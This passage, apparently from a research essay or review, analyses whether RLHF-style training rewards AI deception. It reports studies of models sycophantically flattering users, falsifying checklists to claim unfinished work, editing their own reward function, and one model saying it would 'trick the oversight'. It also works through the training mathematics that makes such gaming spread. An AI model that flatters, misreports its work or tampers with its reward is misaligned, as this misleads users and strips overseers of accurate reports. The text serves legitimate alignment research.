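The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's score with weak labels − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

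If the supervisor is 60% accurate, and the large model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2 model's labels and outperformed that model on a range of language tasks.

The results for reward models were much weaker. In a later test, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), the largest models often recovered more than 50% of the gap on language tasks but rarely more than 20% when they learned to predict preferences. With the accuracies above, recovering 20% of the gap brings the student to 64%, only slightly better than its supervisor. In the original experiments, Burns and colleagues improved the result by first training the student to generate text from the reward-modelling data, which may have made the relevant distinctions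 easier for it to use.

Later work helps explain which mistakes a student can overcome. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75% because each can do things the other can't. It investigates this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find similar effects in simple mathematical models. A student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for features the teacher can't capture.

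This makes the result less reassuring about human blind spots. A language model has learned from human writing, so it may share many of the misconceptions that fool its raters, and its earlier training can't correct those. That training is more likely to correct mistakes raters make when they hurry, such as approving an answer without reading the whole passage.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a more precise account for students that learn by linear methods. Such a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In two of the paper's examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when most of the supervisor's error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when most of it lies inside. The pooling example earlier in this section works the same way, with the reward model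 as the student and the blind spot as the error. Neither result directly shows what happens when developers fine-tune a whole neural network, because linear methods are much simpler.

Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is enough, in general, to determine which of these outcomes will occur. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not the error they share. Some correct labels are necessary, although how many doesn't depend directly on the size of the student's representation. To find out whether a reward model had learned a blind spot from its raters, developers would likewise need some cases where they already knew the right answer.

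Another approach is to teach the student which labels to ignore. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate which of the weak labels are correct. It cites earlier findings that confidently wrong labels can destabilise learning when the student faces unfamiliar data. Consistent human mistakes could produce such labels, because raters who share a blind spot agree with one another.

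### Over-optimisation

Weak-to-strong experiments measure a student's average accuracy. In RLHF, a reward model also has to stay reliable while a policy is trained to maximize its scores, because that training favors outputs the reward model overrates. The reward model can fail at this even if it is more accurate than the raters who supplied its data.

In a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, later extended by Aouad and colleagues, a fixed reward model took the place of human raters, and a second reward model learned from its choices. As optimisation against the second model increased, the score given by the fixed model rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for best-of-N selection and for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

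Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their theory treats the problem as choosing among answers of random quality on the basis of M comparisons. If K is the permitted drift from the base policy, measured as a KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward is

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't increase this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful amount of drift by only about 2.3, so developers can't easily collect their way out of over-optimisation. The predicted dependence on M fitted the experiments well, with the large reward model again standing in for people.

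In the original experiment, the stand-in rater made no mistakes, since it always preferred the answer with the higher true score. The errors came from the second reward model, which had to generalise from a limited number of examples, so these results don't prove that training magnifies raters' mistakes.

A policy that exploits such an error may not fool anyone, since it might produce a strange answer that the reward model scores highly but any human rater would reject at once. New human judgments during training can correct this kind of error, but not errors that the raters themselves miss. Over-optimisation is therefore strong evidence that policies find and exploit errors in a reward, but it doesn't show how many of those errors involve fooling people.

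Researchers also disagree about how inevitable the decline is. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation systematically pushes a policy towards whatever its evaluator can't measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other possible courses: true reward may improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. The paper cites one case where a revised prompt raised a score for the alignment of a model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording that the score rewarded, without making the model more precise at identifying defects. Errors scattered evenly over good and bad outputs would have given optimisation less to exploit.

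### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them individually. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

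A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores it 2 points below. The combined reward favours the frank answer if user feedback has less than a third of the weight, and the flattering answer if it has more. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's post doesn't give the real ones. But its account suggests that one reward signal can suppress another's bias, and that this protection can disappear without anyone intending to reward flattery.

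The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if user trials looked good.

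The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If users approve flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour a flattering model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy, because users may share the mistaken belief behind an answer, whereas a separate rater often won't. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its explanation was an early assessment, not an experiment that separated their effects.

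We also don't know how many of the approving users were fooled. Some may have given a thumbs-up because a false answer seemed correct, while others may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it. Both kinds of rating added to the same reward.

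## Whether deception must occur before it can be rewarded

Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that the model produces misleading behaviour during training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that policy-gradient methods learn only from the current model's own samples. If none of those samples is misleading, the raters' gullibility does not affect what the model learns.

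Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's final layer gives every finite text some probability above zero, unless the generation rules forbid it. A deceptive output is therefore rarely impossible, and the practical question is whether it is likely enough to turn up during training.

### How often a rare behaviour turns up

If each of n independent attempts has probability s of producing a behaviour, the behaviour appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

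| Probability on each attempt | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Over 100,000 attempts, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears ten times on average and almost certainly appears at least once. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10 million has about a 1% chance of appearing at all.

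Deception must also fool the rater to be rewarded. If a model tries to deceive in 1 of every 10,000 attempts at a task, and a tenth of those deceptions fool the rater, then deception earns one reward on average in 100,000 attempts at the task, and there is a 37% chance that it earns none.

The formula from Shapira and colleagues describes ideal training, so it doesn't account for whether a lie ever occurs during training. With an optimisation pressure of β = 20 and an advantage of half a point, it predicts that a lie will rise from 1 in 10 million to about 0.2% of outputs. But about 99% of training runs with 100,000 attempts would never produce the lie, so they could not reward it directly.

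Real runs can be longer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model on about 7,500 maths problems. From the settings they report, it made about 150 attempts at each problem, or roughly 1.1 million in total. The solution to a particular problem therefore had about 150 chances to appear, whereas a trick that worked on every problem would have had over a million. Many deceptive tricks are this general. A policy can claim to have checked its answer on any question, so it may find this trick sooner than the solution to a hard problem. An automatic checker of final answers, like the one Chen and colleagues used, wouldn't reward the claim, but a human rater might.

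### Deception in the base policy

Unlike the 2017 robot, a language model has already been trained on text containing many lies, excuses and sales pitches. *AI Deception* lists imitation of training data as one source of deceptive tendencies, separate from any flaw in the reward. For example, Wen and colleagues' question-answering policy already made up evidence before reinforcement learning.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, measured how often models deceive in a more serious way without being trained to. In one of their tasks, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to falsely show that it had done research. GPT-4o did this in 0.2% of single attempts, even though OpenAI had trained it to be honest. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would include about 200 falsified checklists.

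The smaller GPT-4o-mini never did it in 10,000 attempts, but a true rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce no cases about 5% of the time. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would include about 30 cases. So a developer who tests a model 10,000 times before training and finds no cases can't conclude that none will occur in a longer training run.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then showed each model its reward after an attempt, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same conversation. GPT-4o-mini now falsified the checklist in 2% of conversations, and the highest rate among the other models was 97%. No parameters changed, so the models found the strategy by reasoning about the feedback. This supports Cotra's view that a capable model can work out what would be rewarded without discovering it by chance.

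The setting made that easier than usual, because the prompt drew attention to the low reward and honest work could not earn a high one. Ordinary RLHF doesn't show the policy its score between attempts. But if developers collect training examples from conversations in which the model does see its score, those examples may include strategies the model would almost never try otherwise.

### Whether reinforcement learning finds new strategies

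Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model new strategies or mainly makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They call the second effect sharpening. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where an automatic check supplies the reward. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Sharpening raises pass@1, but the base model, which has not had this training, catches up when both get many attempts.

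Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each model had 128 attempts per problem. To check that the base models weren't just guessing, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, with valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them.

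Wu and colleagues allowed far more attempts, up to 8,192 in maths and 16,384 on a collection of puzzles. One of their models, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning. It solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, a ProRL model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every problem with 2,048 attempts.

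Two other papers suggest that base models are more capable than a single answer shows. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matched a trained model's accuracy without any training, by choosing more carefully among the outputs the base model was already likely to produce.

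Chen and colleagues think such comparisons hide real discoveries. They followed problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a "non-trivial fraction" became solvable during training. The total number of solvable problems still fell because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that standard reinforcement learning made 5.4% of problems newly solvable and 6.3% no longer solvable. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

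The best evidence for discovery comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming task with its own syntax, so no model could have read the solutions. Their base model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it, because no attempt earned a reward.

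The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to produce complete solutions, but less than 1% of the time. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, little changed for about 450 training steps, and then the model suddenly learned to solve almost every problem.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it mostly sharpened a model that had already learned from worked solutions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint. On balance, ordinary reinforcement learning seems to sharpen existing strategies more than it discovers new ones, though it can discover new strategies when rewards along the way lead towards them.

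If the base policy already deceives, the pessimists can be right even if reinforcement learning discovers no new behaviour. An increase from 12% to 96%, as on the graph-colouring puzzle, would be alarming if the behaviour were covering up failures. Discovery matters for deceptions that the base policy would almost never attempt, such as a long and carefully coordinated fraud. These experiments all used automatic rewards, and mostly fairly small models, so they don't show how often much larger models would discover such a fraud under human raters.

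### Making an unsampled output more likely

An update that lowers the probability of one output raises the probability of others, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose that, on a task it can't do, a policy gives a bad answer 99% of the time, admits failure 0.9% of the time and invents a convincing result 0.1% of the time. If penalties for bad answers reduce their share to 50%, and the other two keep their relative proportions, the invented result rises to 5%, even if the policy had never produced it before. A real network wouldn't divide the probability so neatly, but the example shows how punishing honest failures can make a deception likely enough to appear in training.

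Chen and colleagues' experiments include a harmless example of a behaviour becoming more likely without first being sampled and rewarded. In one experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, so every update penalised a wrong answer. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, so correct solutions had become more likely even though the batches used for the updates contained none.

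Some algorithms skip those updates. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO, a popular method, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If every attempt scores zero, none differs from the average, and the reward has no effect. A policy facing an impossible task therefore learns nothing from the reward until one of its attempts scores above zero, whether honestly or through deception.

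In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected 20 problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability and showed the model a teacher's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A model can learn a strategy from someone else's examples without first sampling it, so it could also learn a deceptive strategy from another model's answers if they contained one.

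A reward model trained on human comparisons also makes it less likely that every attempt earns zero reward. It can score the more convincing of two false answers slightly higher, much as partial credit rewarded programs that passed a few more tests. Human approval may therefore guide a policy towards better deception in small steps, where a pass-or-fail check would have given every attempt zero.

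#### Which behaviours gain together

Rewarding one behaviour can also strengthen another that draws on the same skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems that combined two steps and tested them on problems with three. An 8-billion-parameter model got 73.7% right, compared with 46.4% after training without the combined problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game where players combine numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve larger problems and to use arrangements of operations that hadn't appeared in training.

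*OMEGA* (2025), however, reports large gains on skills models had practised but almost none on most problems that required a new approach. Training on two skills separately also didn't always help with problems that combined them.

The answer for deception depends on which of these cases it resembles. A coding model already edits files and describes its work, and falsifying a checklist requires little more. Rewards for exaggerating progress could plausibly make such falsification more likely. They would less obviously encourage an elaborate fraud that required new skills.

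### From mild gaming to serious gaming

Rewarding milder forms of deception first can make a very unlikely form more likely to occur. Suppose a policy would falsify its records once in 10 million attempts, but exaggerates its progress once in 1,000. Rewards make exaggeration common, and the policy then invents a detail once in 1,000 attempts. When invented details are common too, it falsifies records once in 1,000 attempts. If each stage lasts 100,000 attempts, each new behaviour appears about 100 times. Without the earlier stages, the chance of any falsified records in 100,000 attempts would be only about 1%.

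This progression depends on raters rewarding each step, and on each reward making the next step more likely. It would stop at invented details if raters reliably noticed them.

Denison and colleagues tested this kind of escalation in 2024. As McKee-Reid and colleagues describe it, the experiment used five tasks that a model could game, ordered from mild to serious. The tasks began with political sycophancy, moved on to falsified checklists, and ended with one where the model could edit the function that calculated its reward. Training on the earlier tasks sometimes led to more serious gaming, including changes to the reward function, which the models had never practised.

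McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini, with slightly different prompts and with philosophical sycophancy instead of political sycophancy. At each stage, they kept the attempts that earned a high reward, trained the model on them and moved on to the next task. They ran this three times with single attempts and three times with the reflection method, giving both methods the same budget of generated text.

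With single attempts, the model produced fewer than ten usable examples of the third task in two of the three runs. That was too few to train on, so the researchers stopped those runs after the second task. None of the three models changed its reward function. With reflection, the model produced enough examples to continue, and models from two of the three runs later changed the reward function in a small number of tests, without reflecting first. Reflection alone had never led the original model to do so, which suggests that the training on milder gaming contributed.

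One of these models wrote that its change would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". That is fairly direct evidence of strategic deception, but the researchers warn that many other cases were less coherent. Sometimes the model was apparently trying to be helpful by finishing the tasks on the checklist, although the instructions said it was too late.

The experiment was small, and its tasks made escalation easier than it would be in ordinary training. A model could earn a high reward only by gaming, so every example the researchers kept involved gaming. Normal training data would also contain many honest successes, which might change what the model learns.

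Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking examined the question in production environments, which are closer to ordinary training than tasks designed to be gamed. Wang and colleagues write in their 2026 survey of reward hacking that exploiting a flaw in one reward can escalate into concealing intentions, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training. They suggest the model learns to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate problem from doing the task. This is a plausible account of how one kind of gaming could lead to another, but it doesn't establish how many rewards that takes or how often it happens.

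### How much protection the sampling requirement gives

Shard theorists can reply to the pessimists that reinforcement learning can't reward deception a model never attempts, even if that deception would have received more reward than anything else the model could do. This argument works for rare and elaborate deceptions, because a model is unlikely to try them during training. It doesn't rule out rewards for flattery, invented evidence or false claims to have finished a task, because language models may already do these things before reinforcement learning begins.

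Sharpening can strengthen the protection. Suppose a policy initially lies once in 10,000 attempts, and rewards for honest work reduce that rate to once in a million after the first 1,000 attempts. Over 100,000 attempts, the expected number of lies is then about 0.2 instead of 10. The policy is less likely to be rewarded for lying because training reinforced a good honest strategy first. On tasks the policy can't do honestly, there is no such strategy to reinforce, and a policy that keeps failing may keep trying other approaches, including lying.

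Developers could also reduce the rate of lying before reinforcement learning starts, for instance by training the base policy on honest reports of failure. If this cut the rate from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 10 million, they would expect 0.01 lies in 100,000 attempts instead of 10. But if the rate stayed constant during reinforcement learning, a run with 100 million attempts would contain about 10 lies.

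## What a rewarded deception strengthens in the model

Suppose a policy produces a misleading output during training, and the rater believes and rewards it. Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that such rewards build a disposition to deceive, which carries over to unfamiliar situations. Shard theorists reply that the reward strengthens whatever process produced the output, and that process may not have involved any intent to deceive.

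### The rater's mistake and the model's computation

Alex Turner defended this reply in the comments under the essay that introduced shard theory. A commenter called tailcalled had argued that shard theory's account of human learning resembles RLHF and seems to share its flaws. Tailcalled reasoned that if some experience deceives people into signalling that a behaviour was good for others, the shard that leads to that experience will grow stronger.

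Turner considered a case in which an AI says something that makes people wrongly believe it has saved a life, and they reward it. He denied that this has to create a "deception-shard", because the update depends on what was going on in the model, not on whether people were fooled. If the model expected the person to approve of the statement, the reward strengthens approval-seeking, which Turner called bad news "in a different way". If the model was only continuing the text as its earlier training made plausible, the reward strengthens a habit of producing such continuations.

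tailcalled answered that the argument didn't need a general deception shard. The reward strengthens something that repeats what the model did before, which presumably means that people will more often wrongly believe it has saved a life. That something could be deception, approval-seeking or a habit of donating to charities without checking whether they do any good.

The two were partly discussing different situations. Suppose a coding model reports that all its tests passed when it hasn't run them, and the rater approves. tailcalled is right that the reward makes misleading behaviour more common in that situation, since a policy-gradient update raises the probability of a rewarded output regardless of what produced it. But premise 5 is about other situations, where it does matter what produced the output.

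| Why the model made the claim | What the reward strengthens | What the model would probably do if the rater promised to rerun the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reports like this one usually end that way | Writing the usual ending | Make the same claim |
| Confident reports please people | Telling people what they like to hear | Make the claim, unless it has learned that failed checks annoy them |
| The rater was unlikely to check | Lying where a check is unlikely | Run the tests, or admit that it hadn't |

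The words and the reward are the same in every row, but only a model that relied on the rater not checking was deceiving strategically. A habit of writing the usual ending could also spread to medical summaries, accounts and research reports, so Turner's alternatives may be no less harmful than a deception shard, even though they are less sinister.

Turner also replied that if the AI kept repeating its false claim, people would find out and stop rewarding it. That would happen only if someone eventually checked the claim, and in a blind spot raters keep approving because they never find out. He had a better answer to the possibility that the AI had planned to win an undeserved reward. Such an AI was already deceptive before it was rewarded, so the reward can't have made it deceptive, and the pessimist has to explain what did. Pretraining on human text is one possible explanation.

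tailcalled also gave an example from human life. A software developer who suspects a security flaw and says so publicly may alarm the users, and the unpleasant result discourages the developer from speaking up again. Turner accepted that this was a factor pushing towards deception in that kind of situation. He thought it was far too little to support the conclusion that human feedback generates deception, because people receive a great deal of such feedback and we can see how they turn out. If shard theory is true, he argued, processes like RLHF are the only ones known to have produced values that people can live with, so an argument that they must fail has to explain why they worked for people.

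Turner himself mentioned one possible explanation, that people might have built-in tendencies that AI systems lack. Another, which tailcalled suggested, is that people can't reliably deceive each other. If that is the main reason, human experience is reassuring about models that are no better than people at deceiving, but much less reassuring about models that are better at it.

### What an update can strengthen

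*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) applies the same idea to thoughts about reward, which gain strength only if they helped bring the reward about. Someone who goes out for pizza because it will be fun to see friends becomes more likely to go out again to see friends, while someone who goes thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be becomes a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

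Turner then imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. He sees no reason why the AI would try to seize the button, even once it understands what the button does, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash and not its thoughts about the button. He points out that if the training took place in a blue room, nobody would expect the AI to end up pursuing blue walls, although blue walls accompanied reward as reliably as button presses did.

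The same reasoning applies to a rater's false belief. If a model misleads a rater without representing what the rater believes, the reward has no thought about that belief to strengthen. But the trash-collecting AI starts out knowing nothing about rewards, whereas a language model has read about rewards, raters and lies before reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in his essay that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining. He has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, because a model that already has the concept of reward may have thoughts about it that training can strengthen.

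#### Features that were active but unused

In November 2022, Turner corrected the essay, which had described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. He wrote that this isn't true in general of policy-gradient methods. The edited version describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This change weakens the credit-assignment reply, as a simple model shows.

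Suppose a policy decides whether to claim that its work is finished by adding up two signals:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + constant

A higher z makes the claim more likely. a₁ is 1 when the report looks nearly complete, a₂ is 1 when the rater can't check the work, and each is 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature influences the decision. A policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to the reward (relative to the baseline) multiplied by that feature's value.

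Suppose w₁ starts at 3 and w₂ at 0. The policy represents whether the rater can check but does not use this, so only the report's appearance influences the claim. If the policy makes a false claim while both features are active, and the rater rewards it, both weights rise by the same amount. The reward therefore strengthens the connection weighted by w₂, even though that connection had no part in producing the claim. This could not happen if the network did not represent the rater's inability to check.

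Now suppose the policy makes five false claims that the rater can't check, each scoring 1 point above the baseline, and five that the rater does check, each scoring 1 point below. All ten reports look nearly complete. At first, the changes to w₁ cancel out, while those to w₂ add up, because the feature for w₂ is active only when the claim succeeds. A model that began with a careless habit is starting, without needing to plan it, to make false claims selectively, where the rater can't check them. That rule did best in Cotra's example of the altered financial records.

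A real network has many layers, and training changes the features as well as the weights that connect them to the output. Still, the calculation shows more exactly when Turner's reply holds. The model's knowledge of the rater must either be inactive when the reward arrives or be useless for predicting which misleading outputs will succeed. It isn't enough that the model didn't use that knowledge. If raters make mistakes at random, no feature predicts them and training doesn't consistently increase w₂, but it does when raters have a blind spot.

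#### Thoughts that help on every task

Turner explains in a footnote that his claim is about what a network learns easily. He thinks training changes a network most readily by building on concepts it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. A language model already has a concept of lying, which could help a rewarded lie generalise, but it also has narrower concepts, such as the conventions of a progress report, and the reward may strengthen only those.

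The variety of the training tasks may help to decide between them. Turner concedes that if an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each specialised skill is strengthened only by its own task. He adds that the training also favours simply doing the rewarded activities. Thoughts about what the rater will believe apply just as widely, since they could help with code, medical advice and business plans. Shard theory therefore has a counterpart to Ngo and colleagues' argument for premise 5, that a model may learn to be convincing because raters hold the same false beliefs across many tasks.

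*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A note that Turner added in September 2023 limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, without planning ahead in a learned model of the world. These include PPO and the other RLHF algorithms considered here. An algorithm that predicts the reward of several plans and chooses the highest does use reward as a target, and would choose a plan to fool the rater if it predicted that this plan would earn the most reward.

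The dispute matters less for premise 5 than its prominence suggests, because a model that has learned to seek approval or to make its work look finished can be disposed to deceive even if it doesn't pursue reward at all.

### Whether raters have to be impossible to fool

Raters may not need to be perfect if reward doesn't become the model's goal, as Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He criticises a plan in which developers first find a way of grading behaviour that no AI can game, then build an AI that cares only about its grade.

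Turner's example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. If it cares about how many diamonds an expert thinks its plans will produce, it has a motive to look for plans that fool the expert. Turner is 95% confident that for real tasks, any such grading method will give high marks to some plans unrelated to what it was supposed to measure. An AI that cares about diamonds themselves gets nothing it wants by fooling the expert, so he would rather build one than defend a grader against an AI that is trying to trick it.

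In this view, reward is a tool for shaping the model, so the behavior it rewards doesn't have to be the behavior the trainer ultimately wants. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. Turner also quotes David Udell's analogy to raising children. Parents don't need to design a childhood in which a clever child could never gain by behaving badly, because it does no great harm if a childhood occasionally rewards something that would be undesirable in an adult.

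This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a single exploitable mistake that training must produce a deceptive model, but it doesn't show that mistakes are harmless. A trainer who rewards paw-lifting knows that it is a step towards the behavior they want. Raters who approve a false report think they are rewarding honest work, and if they make the same mistake every time, they keep strengthening whatever produced the false report. Turner himself thinks the hard problem is predicting what a given set of rewards will lead an AI to care about, and developers who can't predict that can't tell how much damage the mistaken approvals have done.

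Turner's position also allows for some damage, since he expects an AI to learn many values, as people do, and doesn't think all of them have to be good. A model that cared about people and also had some taste for approval would be influenced by both when making decisions. But he thinks the good values wouldn't count if they were too weak. Someone with a weak aversion to spiders may decide it is silly and get rid of it through therapy, and an AI might discard a weak concern for people, or for honesty, in the same way.

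Turner's evidence from people is suggestive but mixed. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't pursuing any reward his brain could give him. But Turner also retells the case of a woman whose doctors placed an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation so pleasant that she spent whole days pressing the button, lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Turner presents the case as a reason to be glad that people don't simply maximise their brain's reward, but it also shows that a strong reward can overpower values someone already has. The woman could get her reward whenever she pressed the button, though, and shard theorists expect a reward that comes rarely or inconsistently to have much less effect.

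### How slowly a rare payoff builds a habit

A policy with only two options shows how much difference rarity makes. Suppose that in some situation the policy chooses a misleading output with probability p and an honest one otherwise. A single parameter z sets the probability through p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the misleading output earns Δ more reward than the honest one. Averaged over the policy's choices, the policy-gradient update changes z at the rate

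dz/dt = Δ p(1 − p)

When z changes, p changes p(1 − p) times as fast. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = Δ p²(1 − p)²

Rarity slows learning in two ways, which is why p appears squared. The policy seldom produces the misleading output, so it seldom receives the extra reward. When it does, the resulting change in z barely changes a small probability. Raising z by 1 raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

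While p is small, the factor (1 − p)² is close to 1, and 1/p falls at a steady rate of Δ. The behaviour therefore stops being rare after about 1/(Δp) units of time, where p is the starting value. Time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 updates. The table uses an advantage of Δ = 0.5.

| Starting probability of misleading | 1/(Δp) | Exact time to reach 50% | Time to reach 50% with a natural gradient |
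|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 27 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 200 | 216 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,026 | 13.8 |

With the ordinary update, a policy that starts by misleading the rater 0.1% of the time takes about 75 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. If training stopped after 500 units, the policy that started at 10% would be misleading the rater almost every time, while the one that started at 0.1% would have reached only about 0.13%, even though both stood to gain the same advantage. This is the most exact version of the claim that rare rewards strengthen a behavior only slightly, and it also gives the speed of learning, which the formula from Shapira and colleagues leaves out.

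The last column shows how much the result depends on the algorithm. A natural policy gradient rescales each update to compensate for the way z affects p, which gives dp/dt = Δp(1 − p). With this algorithm, starting at 0.1% takes only about three times as long as starting at 10%. Developers usually train language models with optimisers that rescale updates in other ways, so real training may not match either column.

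The two-option policy also leaves out rewards from other situations. In a real network, those rewards may make a rare behaviour increase faster or make it decline.

#### When honest attempts fail

Some popular algorithms give rare successes much more weight. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each output's score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how widely they vary. The update uses this result, called the advantage, in place of the reward minus the baseline.

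Suppose a group has 16 outputs, one of which misleads the rater and earns 1 point. The other 15 are honest and earn either 1 or 0.

| Honest outputs that earn 1 point | Average score | Standard deviation | Advantage of the misleading output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | 0.242 | 3.87 |
| 7 of 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 14 of 15 | 0.9375 | 0.242 | 0.26 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If every honest attempt fails, the misleading output gets an advantage of about 3.9, which is 15 times what it gets when all but one of the honest attempts succeed, even though the rater gives it one point in both cases. So a successful deception influences training far more on a task the policy can't do honestly than on one it usually gets right.

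Dividing by the standard deviation also means that when only one output's reward differs from the rest, the size of the difference doesn't affect its advantage. If the 15 honest outputs all scored 0.50 and the misleading one scored 0.51, its advantage would still be about 3.9. Under the ordinary update, with a score difference of 0.01 points and a starting rate of 0.1%, the escape time would be about 100,000 units. With normalised groups of 16, it is about 260 units whether the misleading output scores 0.01 or 0.5 points more than the others.

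The behaviour still has to occur before training can strengthen it. At a rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no misleading output, and the escape time still grows in proportion to 1/p. Those groups strengthen a competing habit on tasks where honest attempts sometimes succeed, but they produce no update on a task where all honest attempts earn the same low score.

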